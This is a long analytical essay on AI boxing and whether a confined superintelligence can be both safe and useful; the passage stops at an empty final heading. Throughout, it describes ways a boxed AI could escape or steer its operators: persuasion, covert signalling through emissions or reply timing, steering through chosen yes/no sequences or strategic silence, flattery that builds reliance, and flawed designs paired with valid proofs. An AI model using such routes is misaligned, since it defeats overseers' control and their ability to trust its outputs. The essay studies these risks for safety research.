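# The tradeoff between usefulness and safety in AI boxing

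## What an AI box is and what the tradeoff claims

AI boxing means running a powerful artificial intelligence so that it can affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels that its operators have approved in advance. A simple AI box would be an offline computer in a locked room, with a text terminal that a single operator reads. Most of the writing on boxes is about whether people could get work out of a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people in almost every field, without having to trust it.

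Boxing is attractive because it does not depend on the AI's goals. A box that works should contain a hostile system as well as a friendly one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought that physical confinement was easy to set up, could be applied to machines designed without safety in mind, and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. He thought its main drawback was lost functionality.

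A boxed AI's ability to help and its ability to harm both depend on its influence, meaning its ability to change what happens outside the box by choosing one output over another. Both also pass through the same channels. The argument is therefore that a box can't be both safe and very useful, and that people who own one will eventually want to loosen it.

### The parts of a box

Danaher (2014), in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), divides an AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator that acts on the world. Boxing restricts the sensor and the actuator but leaves the processor's intelligence unchanged.

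An output channel is any route by which information or action gets from the AI to the outside, such as the operator's screen. Some channels are unintended. In 1975, Steve Dompier wrote a program that played music on a nearby transistor radio through the electromagnetic emissions of an Altair 8800, an early microcomputer with an unshielded case. Bostrom cites this example to show that a machine with no arms and no network might still transmit signals just by running the right computations.

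Physical containment cuts off the AI's physical means of acting. It can involve removing robotic arms or putting the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that would block radio signals like those that carried Dompier's tune. Informational containment limits what the AI can learn and what it can tell people. The usual example is a machine with no internet connection that types its replies on a teletype or, in the extreme case, answers only yes or no. Danaher includes limits on information going in and coming out, while Bostrom's definition covers only what leaves the box. Bostrom classes limits on what goes in as stunting. This difference matters little here because the tradeoff is about outputs.

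The two kinds of containment address different threats. *AI Boxing*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists two challenges: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from persuading its human contact to let it out. A Faraday cage helps with the first challenge but does not prevent persuasion.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom points out that a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle, but the boxing debate is about one that could answer questions on any subject better than people can. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong contrasted oracles with two other kinds of superintelligence, genies, which carry out a command in the world and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own goals. He called both obviously dangerous. An oracle suits a box because it only needs to send out text, whereas a genie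 needs a way to act on the physical world. Bostrom considered locking a genie inside a sealed space where it could build things, but he concluded that the convenience was hardly worth the loss of security, since an oracle could print a blueprint for people to inspect and build from.

An oracle is not always boxed. For example, a question-answering system with a live internet connection is an unboxed oracle.

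### Boxing, stunting and safe goals

Bostrom divided methods for controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. Boxing is a form of capability control, along with incentives, tripwires (monitors that shut the system down at signs of dangerous activity) and stunting.

Boxing is easy to confuse with stunting, which makes the AI itself less capable by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or limiting its data. A box can hold an AI of any capability. Bostrom thought that relying on stunting creates a dilemma. If the AI is stunted too little, it may be intelligent enough to find a way to make itself smarter, and the restraint fails. If it is stunted too much, it is safe but unintelligent software, and somebody else's unstunted system could still set off the runaway growth in machine intelligence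 that the stunting was supposed to prevent, perhaps slightly later.

Bostrom thinks that restricting the AI to harmless-looking data does not solve this problem. If its builders gave it only facts about peptide chemistry, a shrewd AI could still look at which facts were present and which were missing, and infer something about the state of human science, the instruments chemists own, and even the kind of minds that designed the experiments. That is easy to believe, but he also raises a much larger claim, though only as a possibility, that a superintelligence might work out a good deal about the world from introspection and a priori reasoning, with no data at all.

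Stunting and boxing both make an AI less useful, but a stunted AI may never find the cure for a disease, while a boxed AI may find it and be unable to pass it on in a form that doctors can use. Unlike stunting, boxing therefore leaves open the hope that a cleverly chosen channel will let the AI communicate the cure while blocking everything else.

Motivation selection means giving the AI safe goals. In the modest version, which Bostrom calls domesticity, the builders try to make an AI that wants to act only on a small scale and through a few means. He thought this went naturally with physical containment, since the AI would be both unable and unwilling to escape. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, a page on an alignment wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, uses "boxing" more loosely and counts the design of such preferences as part of boxing theory. The narrower usage, which excludes the AI's goals,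 makes the tradeoff easier to test. If a box works only when the AI does not want to leave, the safety comes mostly from the goals rather than the box.

### How the claim took shape

The hope of safe confinement came before the objection to it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described sealed laboratories for assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves out of control. Each laboratory would be the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break through its layers of sensors would set off a charge that melted the contents. It was "designed to let out information, but not dangerous replicators or dangerous tools". Engineers could try anything inside, and a design could go into production outside after a public review of its safety.

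Drexler was confident about containing replicators because simple ones have no intelligence and nobody designs them to escape, a reason that does not carry over to AI. He expected a harder contest with intelligent opponents, such as people trying to steal assemblers. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge disagrees with an argument he attributes to Drexler, that rules or physical confinement could also hold superhuman machines, so that people could examine their results and use them safely.

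Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you do. He says only that there is "little doubt" that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". Much of the argument's force comes from the difference in speed, since a minute that the masters spend reading one message gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next. But speed alone gives the prisoner no knowledge of the masters, whereas a reader imagining himself in that house already knows from a lifetime of experience what people are like.

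The words "helpful advice" matter more than the speed. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the essay, the prisoner only finds "a way to escape", which need not involve advice. The "helpful advice" wording makes the stronger argument because the masters follow the advice for being good, and following it lets the prisoner out.

Vinge also argued that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to be safe, the machine would be clearly inferior to unfettered versions, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous ones. He was writing about built-in rules rather than confinement, but the reasoning should apply to any restriction that reduces a machine's ability.

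In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied question-answering AIs, or oracles, because controlling superintelligence in general had proved harder than expected. They critiqued various methods of controlling an oracle and judged that even this narrow approach poses considerable challenges.

Bostrom's book then took boxing to its extreme, arguing that an AI in complete physical and informational isolation would be rather useless because it would have no effect on the outside world. Danaher added that some sponsors and developers may not tolerate the loss of function. Grace was more pessimistic in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. She wrote that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use it at full capacity, and that a less careful project may get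 ahead in the meantime, though she added that this view might be too pessimistic.

In Arbital's formulation, which is the most exact, the central difficulty of boxing is to find a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to be pivotal. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal" to mean large enough to end the danger from other, uncontrolled AIs, so a boxed AI that only cured a major disease would not qualify. An oracle that reports only whether a given theorem has a proof would also fall short, according to Arbital, because there is "no known way" to save the world with one, which leaves open the possibility that someone will find a way.

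### The argument in five premises

Put in order, what these writers claim comes to this:

1. A boxed AI benefits people only through outputs that they use.
2. Whoever chooses an output that people use can affect the world.
3. Narrowing the outputs therefore lowers the benefit and the danger together.
4. A box narrow enough to be safe yields too little to matter.
5. So its owners, or their rivals, will widen it.

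Premises 2 to 5 are separate claims and can fail separately, although the "therefore" and the "so" make them look like a single chain. Premise 2 fails if the AI can choose an output without being able to steer what people do with it. Premise 3 doesn't specify how fast danger and benefit fall as the outputs narrow. If danger falls much faster, there may be a good intermediate level of restriction, and then premise 4 is false even though premise 3 is true. Premise 4 also depends on what counts as mattering. Almost nothing matters enough by Arbital's standard, but a hospital or a mathematics department would set a much lower one. Premise 5 is a prediction about people. Owners might accept a narrow box that gives them little because they know a wide one is dangerous, or they might widen a box that already yields plenty to get more.

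Premise 1 looks almost true by definition, since an AI that nobody hears from can hardly help anyone. The most likely exception is an AI that people run only to observe it. Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence, seals it off, and studies how it behaves without asking it questions or giving it orders. Whatever the laboratory learns is still information that has left the box, so its instruments are an output channel, even if nobody has labelled them as one. David Chalmers made the same point in 2010 about what he called a "leakproof" system. If nothing leaks out, nobody can observe the system, and there is little point in building it.

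A stricter case is a problem for premise 1. Bostrom mentions in a note that someone might value, for its own sake, what goes on inside a system that no outsider will ever observe. Someone who wanted more happy minds in the universe could build a sealed computer full of them and get exactly what he wanted with no output. Premise 1 therefore has to exclude such cases and cover only what people usually want from an oracle, which is answers, designs and discoveries. This weakens the argument very little, because those are useful only if someone outside the box receives them.

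Bostrom lists what an outsider could observe about a sealed machine: its power consumption, its processor and memory use, its computational states, and any traces left after a shutdown. Unlike the ants, an AI that expects someone to look at any of these can choose what that person will see. In his example, it might malfunction in whichever way makes people most likely to switch it on again.

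## Why useful answers also give the AI influence

If an engineer asks an oracle which of two bridge designs will last longer and builds the one it names, the oracle has chosen the bridge. This is an example of premise 2, that whoever chooses an output people use can affect the world. Even researchers who hope to build a safe oracle accept this premise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system and concedes that any question-answering AI acts on the world indirectly, through its users' decisions.

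A stronger container does not remove this influence. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes software that surrounds an AI and lets through only approved kinds of action, with a mathematical proof that nothing else can pass. The guarantee holds however capable the AI becomes, as long as the running program matches its specification. But it does not cover whether the AI's answers are true or whether people can resist being persuaded by them. Even if operators proved that only "yes" and "no" can leave the box, they might not know what a "yes" would lead them to do.

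Premise 3, that narrowing the AI's outputs reduces both the benefit and the danger, is less obvious. The main proposals for safe oracles are meant to reduce the danger more than the benefit.

### Short answers and long conversations

*Thinking inside the box* concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why free conversation is a problem. It cites five games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade other players to release him, although each would receive $10 for refusing. He succeeded in three. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence about trained operators guarding a real system, but they show that a player with only human intelligence could sometimes win release through argument alone.

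The companion paper's remedy is throttling, which means limiting how much the AI may output. An AI that can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" cannot make speeches or promises, and it would take considerably longer to manipulate anyone.

Throttling does not limit what operators can ask, because they can split a large question into small ones. To find the best of 1,048,576 chemical compounds, they could ask whether it lies in the first half of the list, then whether it lies in the first half of what remains, and so on until they have identified it with twenty yes-or-no answers. Those answers can form 1,048,576 different sequences, each leading to a different compound, so a hostile AI can steer the operators to whichever compound it prefers. Each further question doubles both the number of compounds the operators can search and the number of sequences the AI can choose from.

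Longer answers raise the same issue. If the AI may give a probability to three significant figures, each reply carries about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The companion paper counts this as an added risk, but notes that operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. The total information that people receive and act on therefore matters more than the length of any one reply.

Counting sequences gives only a rough measure of influence. One answer about whether a reactor is safe to switch on could matter far more than a thousand answers about the digits of pi, which give an AI almost no power over anyone.

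An AI can steer people even by answering "undetermined". If a laboratory asks about each of its research projects and keeps hearing "undetermined" about one, it will probably move its money elsewhere. A false "yes" might come to light when an experiment fails, but nobody can easily show that an AI could have settled a question it declined to settle. An AI that wanted to hold back a field could therefore do so without telling a lie that anyone would catch.

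Repeated answers have another effect, which is that people get used to following them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who consults an advice-only AI over many rounds. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The AI can send a plain answer, which leaves ε alone, or a message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. In the version where reliance never fades, such a message changes ε as follows:

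ε (next round) = ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is the fraction of the user's remaining independence that one message removes. The AI's reward is the user's approval. A flattering message earns slightly less approval now because it is less useful, but it makes the user defer more, and a user who defers more will rate later answers more highly.

In Oberman's worked example, each reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 and removes 1% of the user's remaining independence. Approval rises one for one with the user's reliance, ε, and the AI values each round 5% less than the one before. The AI does best by just answering if ε is reset to zero every 15 rounds, but building reliance becomes worthwhile once resets are 16 rounds apart. With no resets, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI would send 64 reliance-building messages in a row, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time.

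The numbers are illustrative, and Oberman calls the model a caricature. It leaves out people who learn something from advice and then make a plan of their own. Its reset might also work better than a real one, since a user's habits remain after the machine's memory is wiped. But the model shows why checking answers one at a time can miss the problem. A message can make a person more reliant on the AI even when it recommends what they were going to do anyway. Oberman's two safeguards both reduce usefulness. A fixed cap on influence limits good advice along with bad, and frequent resets erase memory that would have helped the user.

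### Keeping the AI ignorant of people

Operators can also restrict what the AI knows. Deliberately manipulating people takes some idea of what they believe and want, so an AI that knows nothing about people should be bad at it. But this restriction also makes the AI less useful. It could still work out how strong an alloy will be, but it could not predict whether patients will keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects, or how voters will respond to a new tax, because those answers depend on the same knowledge that manipulation does.

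Operators may not gain much safety by limiting what they tell the AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks limits on input as less useful than resetting the AI after each run, or than running it inside several layers of simulated computers, because every question reveals some information and operators can't tell how much. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a piece of data. Nobody can compute this length in general, but a superintelligence would estimate it better than people can, so it could find patterns in a question that the people asking it didn't know were there.

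This shows that operators cannot guarantee that the AI is ignorant, though it may still learn too little to manipulate anyone. A forty-character question carries at most a few hundred bits, however cleverly the AI reads it. But a serious research project needs far more than forty characters, so people have to disclose more to get more help.

An AI can also do harm without understanding psychology. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that an oracle confined to one subject could still give answers that are hard to verify and that advance a plan its user knows nothing about. An AI that designs machine parts, for example, could advance such a plan knowing only that somebody will build them.

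### A choice between four plans

An example with made-up numbers makes premise 3 easier to test. Suppose operators have to carry out one of four plans, worth +10, +2, 0 and −12 to them, and cannot tell which is which. If they guess, they get 0 on average. An AI that knows the values will name the plan worth +10 if it is honest and the plan worth −12 if it is hostile.

Now suppose the operators draw two of the plans at random and let the AI choose only between those. The honest AI then gets them a plan worth 5.7 on average, and the hostile one gets them a plan worth −5.7 on average. Alternatively, they could let the AI choose freely but first run a check that removes any plan worth less than zero.

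| What the AI may choose from | Average if operators guess | Honest AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four plans | 0 | +10 | −12 |
| Two plans drawn at random | 0 | +5.7 on average | −5.7 on average |
| The three plans that pass the check | +4 | +10 | 0 |

The AI's choice can bring benefit or danger because the plans differ in how good their outcomes are. If all four plans were worth the same, it would not matter whether the AI was honest or hostile. Drawing two plans at random narrows the range of outcomes at both ends, which removes roughly half of both the benefit and the danger. Premise 3 holds for lists that nobody has checked.

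The check breaks this symmetry by removing only the worst outcomes. The honest AI still delivers +10, while the hostile one can do no worse than 0. But the check also replaces part of the AI's contribution. Operators who guess among the three remaining plans already average 4, so the honest AI's gain over guessing falls from 10 to 6. If the check could identify the best plan by itself, the operators would not need the AI.

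The example also assumes a perfect check. If the check misses the −12 plan one time in ten, operators who guess will carry it out only one time in forty, because they must also happen to pick it. A hostile AI will choose it every time the check misses it. Longer lists make this worse. With twenty harmful plans and an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each, the check will miss at least one 88% of the time, leaving the AI a harmful plan to choose.

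Operators who cannot check every answer can check a sample. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of the answers. The operators must pick these answers at random after the AI has replied, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. According to the paper, this should give a good estimate of how trustworthy the AI is, no matter how many questions people ask.

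That seems too optimistic for a hostile AI that can afford to wait. A thousand correct answers are compatible with an error rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in a million. That rate may be tolerable if the errors are scattered at random, but much less so if the AI saves them for the questions that matter most. The method also excludes every question that people could never have solved, and answering those is a large part of why anyone would want a superintelligence.

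### An AI with no stake in its answers

Besides a check, another way out of the tradeoff is to challenge the assumption, behind premise 2, that the AI cares what its answers cause. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs based on this idea. It assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible output would persuade people to release it.

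A counterfactual oracle is an AI that gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Operators ask it to predict something measurable, such as a company's profit. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the AI according to how close its prediction was. The rest of the time, the AI gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. It therefore can't increase its reward by tricking readers, and it does best by accurately predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

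Premise 2 still holds, strictly speaking, because a published forecast of a company's profit can change the profit. But *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which maps how an AI's choices affect its reward, finds that the AI no longer has an incentive to influence the actual world. The safety comes from the reward rather than the box, so it depends on the AI actually pursuing the reward its designers gave it. It also requires an automatic scoring system that the AI cannot manipulate.

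The drawback is that people can ask only about things an automatic system can score later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody still tests the treatment when nobody reads the answer. The predictions are also wrong whenever publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, a company whose forecast became public earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for public ones.

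*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an ordinary oracle, rewarded for being right, may phrase an answer so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. But someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that helps prevent the disaster. A counterfactual oracle can describe the disaster that would occur without its warning, and it loses no reward if people then prevent it.

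The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its operators already believe to be safe. The AI may still have an incentive to escape, but no single answer on the list should let it out. Its reward must depend only on the current question, or it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release.

A short list limits what the AI can say, and operators can't always get around this by using several oracles. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. Some questions also cost more to ask. To find out which research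 project deserves funding, operators might have to fund a second project chosen at random and reward the AI for how much better its choice does than the random one.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to train an AI that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Their predictor learns to assign probabilities to statements from a fixed body of data, and what happens after people use a prediction doesn't affect that training. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. A separate safeguard withholds an answer when the predicted harm from releasing it is too high, which makes the system somewhat less useful.

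In their central theorem, Bengio and colleagues show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not happen to favour them. They give arguments for both conditions but no measurements, and they describe the data-labelling step only as a set of requirements. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

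Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem even for a predictor with no goals. Suppose it must predict whether a bank will fail, and depositors will believe its answer. A "yes" would cause a run that makes the bank fail, while a "no" would keep depositors calm and the bank open. Both answers would be accurate, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. This moves the influence from the predictor to whoever writes the rules.

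### Judging each channel by its benefit and risk

If benefit and danger don't always fall at the same rate, operators could look for channels that offer a lot of benefit and little danger. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 forum post, proposes that researchers open a new channel to a boxed AI only if the channel's expected scientific benefit exceeds the expected harm from the AI using it to manipulate them and escape.

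The post compares channels by their benefit and risk per bit. An automated test that reports a single percentage does well, because researchers could learn something important from it while giving the AI little room to manipulate them. Having people read everything the AI writes does badly. The researchers would start with the tests that are most informative per bit, and move on to tests with longer outputs only if the AI passed and the expected benefit still justified the risk.

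The rule also applies to tools that look inside an AI to explain its behaviour, because they carry information from the AI to its operators, even though people usually count them as safety measures. According to the post, a team working with a sufficiently capable AI should remove a tool or a researcher unless the information gained justifies the risk. With a weak AI, the team can allow far more tools and researchers, since the risk is low and the results may help people understand stronger systems later.

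Applying the rule would require at least three estimates: how much a planned experiment will teach, how secure the box is, and how good an AI of unknown ability is at manipulating people. According to the post, the first is notoriously difficult to estimate and the last probably is too. The post also gives a reason to doubt that bits are the right unit: the same message is less dangerous to someone who has a week to think about it.

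The size of the possible loss makes this harder. Suppose a channel provides 1 unit of scientific benefit and an escape would do a million units of harm. The operators then need to know whether opening the channel raises the chance of escape by more than one in a million. The post suggests a contest in which skilled persuaders play the AI and researchers score points for getting correct answers out of it without letting it escape. That could show which of two boxes is leakier. But to establish a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, the organisers would need about three million games with no escapes. Even then, they would have measured the rate only for human persuaders.

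Commenters on the post disagreed about whether better boxes are worth the effort. One wrote that most of the security has to come from building an AI that does not need a box. Another objected that people benefit greatly from fallible security measures, even though the internet and modern operating systems are full of holes. The reply was that once an unfriendly and reasonably capable AI is running, people are probably doomed, and a box might only double a tiny chance of survival. The comparison with the internet is persuasive for failures that people can survive and learn from, as they usually can with a hacked computer. It is weaker for a superintelligence, because people might not survive the first escape.

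## How much a tightly restricted AI can still deliver

According to Premise 4, a box narrow enough to be safe yields too little to matter. The standard example is Arbital's theorem-proving oracle, which comes at the end of an imagined argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who thinks she is giving up too much for too little safety.

Bob's first objection is that an oracle's advantages may not make up for its limits. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from the next, uncontrolled superintelligence. That would be much harder for an oracle, so Bob would choose one only if it were a lot safer or a lot easier to build. He would not choose one that was only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

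Alice responds by adding restrictions. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link for its answers, and Bob says that the currents in its transistors also give off radio waves. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She stops telling it about humans, and he says it may deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answers to a few bits. Bob points out that the AI could also send signals by varying how long it takes to reply, so she fixes the timing.

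Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits of output from an AI. Alice would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. A one-bit answer to that question could be very valuable. But Bob won't trust the answer because so much depends on it, and a hostile AI could name the policy that leads to another hostile AI.

Alice then gives up almost everything the AI could offer. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for most of mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the checker. Whether the theorem has a proof was settled before anyone switched the AI on, so the AI can reveal the answer or fail to reveal it, but can't change it. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

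### What Bob means by useless

Alice protests that her oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob doesn't really dispute this, and he accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he argues that none of this would save the world. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study how to make advanced AI safe. Bob says most of the work there is thinking up the theorems, so owning the oracle from the start would have put MIRI ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

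So Alice lets the AI suggest theorems, for example about how to design a safe AI. That would help MIRI, but Bob is worried again because the AI could propose a design with a hidden flaw that lets it take over later, along with a valid proof of some property of the design.

Calling a tightly restricted AI "useless" therefore means only that it is not pivotal. The case for such a high standard assumes that, unless someone meets it, somebody will eventually build an uncontrolled superintelligence that kills everyone. In that case, two centuries of extra mathematics might enrich the time left but would not prevent the catastrophe. People could agree to build only theorem-proving oracles, but they would have to keep the agreement indefinitely, and the oracles would not help enforce it.

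Both of those conditions are open to dispute, and if either is false, ordinary scientific and commercial value counts again. Even if both are true, many modest contributions might add up to safety. Bob dismisses this as adding one more thing to a big pool, but he doesn't show that the total will be too small. The bar also nearly guarantees a tradeoff between usefulness and safety. An answer powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project in the world could cause a catastrophe if it is wrong, so accepting only pivotal answers rules out most of the safe ones.

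*Superintelligence 13* gives two reasons why Grace's pessimism might be excessive. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared people's goals, if people interacted with it in the right way. Or it might at least help them reach a more stable situation, which is much easier than ending the danger all at once. Grace points to a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for safely getting an unfriendly AI to solve some kinds of problems. Christiano also proposed a cryptographic box, which uses homomorphic encryption to compute on data without decrypting it. The AI's activity inside the box would look like noise to anyone without the key, and its owners would decrypt only the result they had agreed to read.

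### Proofs that leave the AI no choice

A hostile AI can steer people with a series of yes-or-no answers if nobody checks the answers, but it can't do this if it has to prove each one.

Suppose engineers can state exactly what a circuit must do, so that a program can quickly test any design. Whether a working design exists is then a question in the class NP, which means that whenever the answer is yes, some certificate (here, a working design) lets a program confirm it quickly. If the engineers ask for the shortest design that passes, with ties broken by alphabetical order, only one design qualifies, and they can recover it one bit at a time with yes-or-no questions. Each question has one correct answer, and the AI can either prove it or stay silent.

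Producing a working design proves that one exists, but it doesn't prove that no shorter one does. Interactive proofs can establish negative claims like this by having a weak verifier put unpredictable questions to a much more powerful prover that nobody trusts. In the textbook example, the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network with the dots relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

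Interactive proofs can settle a surprisingly wide range of problems. They cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in generalised versions of many games. The AI would still have to find the answers, and nobody knows how much extra work proving them would take.

An oracle of this kind could prove theorems, design software and hardware to an exact specification, find security holes and break codes. These abilities would probably be worth a fortune without being pivotal. Designing molecular machines would be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could write a specification for them.

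The hard part is now specifying completely what people want. The AI can't hide anything in its answer, but the shortest circuit that meets a careless specification may catch fire, even if the AI has no malicious intent. The restrictions also don't stop the AI's owners from doing harm, since they could ask for a proven method of breaking into a bank and use it.

The AI can still steer people by staying silent. Operators could prevent this by deciding beforehand on the whole sequence of questions and what they will do after each refusal, but their plan would have to succeed without any improvising.

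*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, by Sarma and Hay, suggests starting from existing software. It treats computer algebra systems, which scientists use to solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. Theorem provers establish that a mathematical structure or a piece of software has some stated property. Sarma and Hay want to combine the two, partly because the result could help prove that other components of an AI system work correctly. A proof that a box's software has no security holes would be a modest contribution to safety, and the AI would need only a narrow output channel to deliver it.

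### Asking for plans

Most of what people want from a superintelligence can't be formally specified. For such requests, *Thinking inside the box* advises operators to ask for specific answers that they can check and whose effects they can reverse. It suggests questions about AI safety, among others, and accepts that this approach will lose some efficiency. A candidate drug is a good fit because trials can test it and doctors can stop giving it if it turns out to be harmful, although trials take years and the AI may know a faster route. A plan to rebuild the world's banking system all at once is a bad fit, even if it is specific, because its effects would be hard to reverse.

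Operators can also reduce the risk by asking fewer questions. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) argues that solving the big problems may take only a limited number of answers. If an oracle makes a tragic error once in 10,000 uses, the chance of no such error is 90% over 1,000 uses and 67% over 4,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are accidents, equally likely on every use, but a hostile AI could choose when to act. Turchin is relying on a middle range of intelligence, in which an AI is clever enough to help but not to break out. He does not claim that rationing would work on a superintelligence, which he thinks would be unsafe to run even once.

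He also suggests using the oracle once, to write the code for a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs, and then using the narrow AI instead. This limits the oracle to one answer, but that answer is a program people will run repeatedly.

Taken further, this becomes the objection that an oracle can be as dangerous as a genie. Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 15*, which covers Bostrom's chapter on oracles and genies, that each kind of AI could more or less emulate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately do. If an oracle writes the code for a genie and the oracle's owner runs that code, the owner has a genie. Bob likewise tells Alice that such an oracle is as useful as a genie and no easier to build safely.

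The usual defence is that people can inspect the plan before they carry it out, though how much that helps depends on the plan. An engineer can check the design of a bridge, but nobody can inspect a million lines of code from a far better programmer and be sure of having found every flaw. An explanation from the AI may not help either. Grace points out that a preview of a large and complicated future has to leave most of it out, so an AI that is wrong about what people value may not know which details to mention. The objection is therefore strong for designs for new AIs and weak for designs for bridges, and an oracle's owners can decide which to ask for.

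### The 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They are the closest thing so far to a test of how useful Alice's oracle would be. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Each selected result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

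This model is worth comparing to a boxed AI because OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, as Alice's checker would. But the release doesn't justify calling the model boxed, since people received whole manuscripts and summaries of its reasoning, which carry far more information than a 0 or a 1.

Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so readers had to judge the rest without one. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error came to light and revised fourteen others. The withdrawals are why some counts give 719 manuscripts. Human readers may struggle to keep up. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal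 editor, he would have rejected it.

An earlier, much smaller release did better. In August 2026, OpenAI published its model Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contained no skipped steps. Full checking is therefore possible for research mathematics, at least for ten selected problems.

Even a complete Lean proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 minus 3 is 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that no customer can overdraw, and somebody writes this as "balance minus withdrawal is at least zero", using natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof immediately, because the statement is true for every withdrawal, including a million dollars from an empty account.

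It therefore matters who writes the statement. Alice's people chose their theorem before the AI started. In August, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, humans and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then formalised each argument. An honest model can save experts a lot of time by doing this, but a hostile one could prove something subtly different from what people had asked, and the checker would still accept the proof. OpenAI did not publish the prompts for the October results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't easily see how much of each statement people had fixed in advance.

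If most of the results survive, Bob was right that some fields of mathematics would advance rapidly, and premise 4 is false by any mathematician's standard. That would not affect his claim that such progress wouldn't save the world. Alice's design also discards the proofs, which hold much of the value. Mathematicians would learn from a single 1 that a conjecture is true, but they wouldn't learn any technique they could use on the next one.

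### Asking AI for safety research

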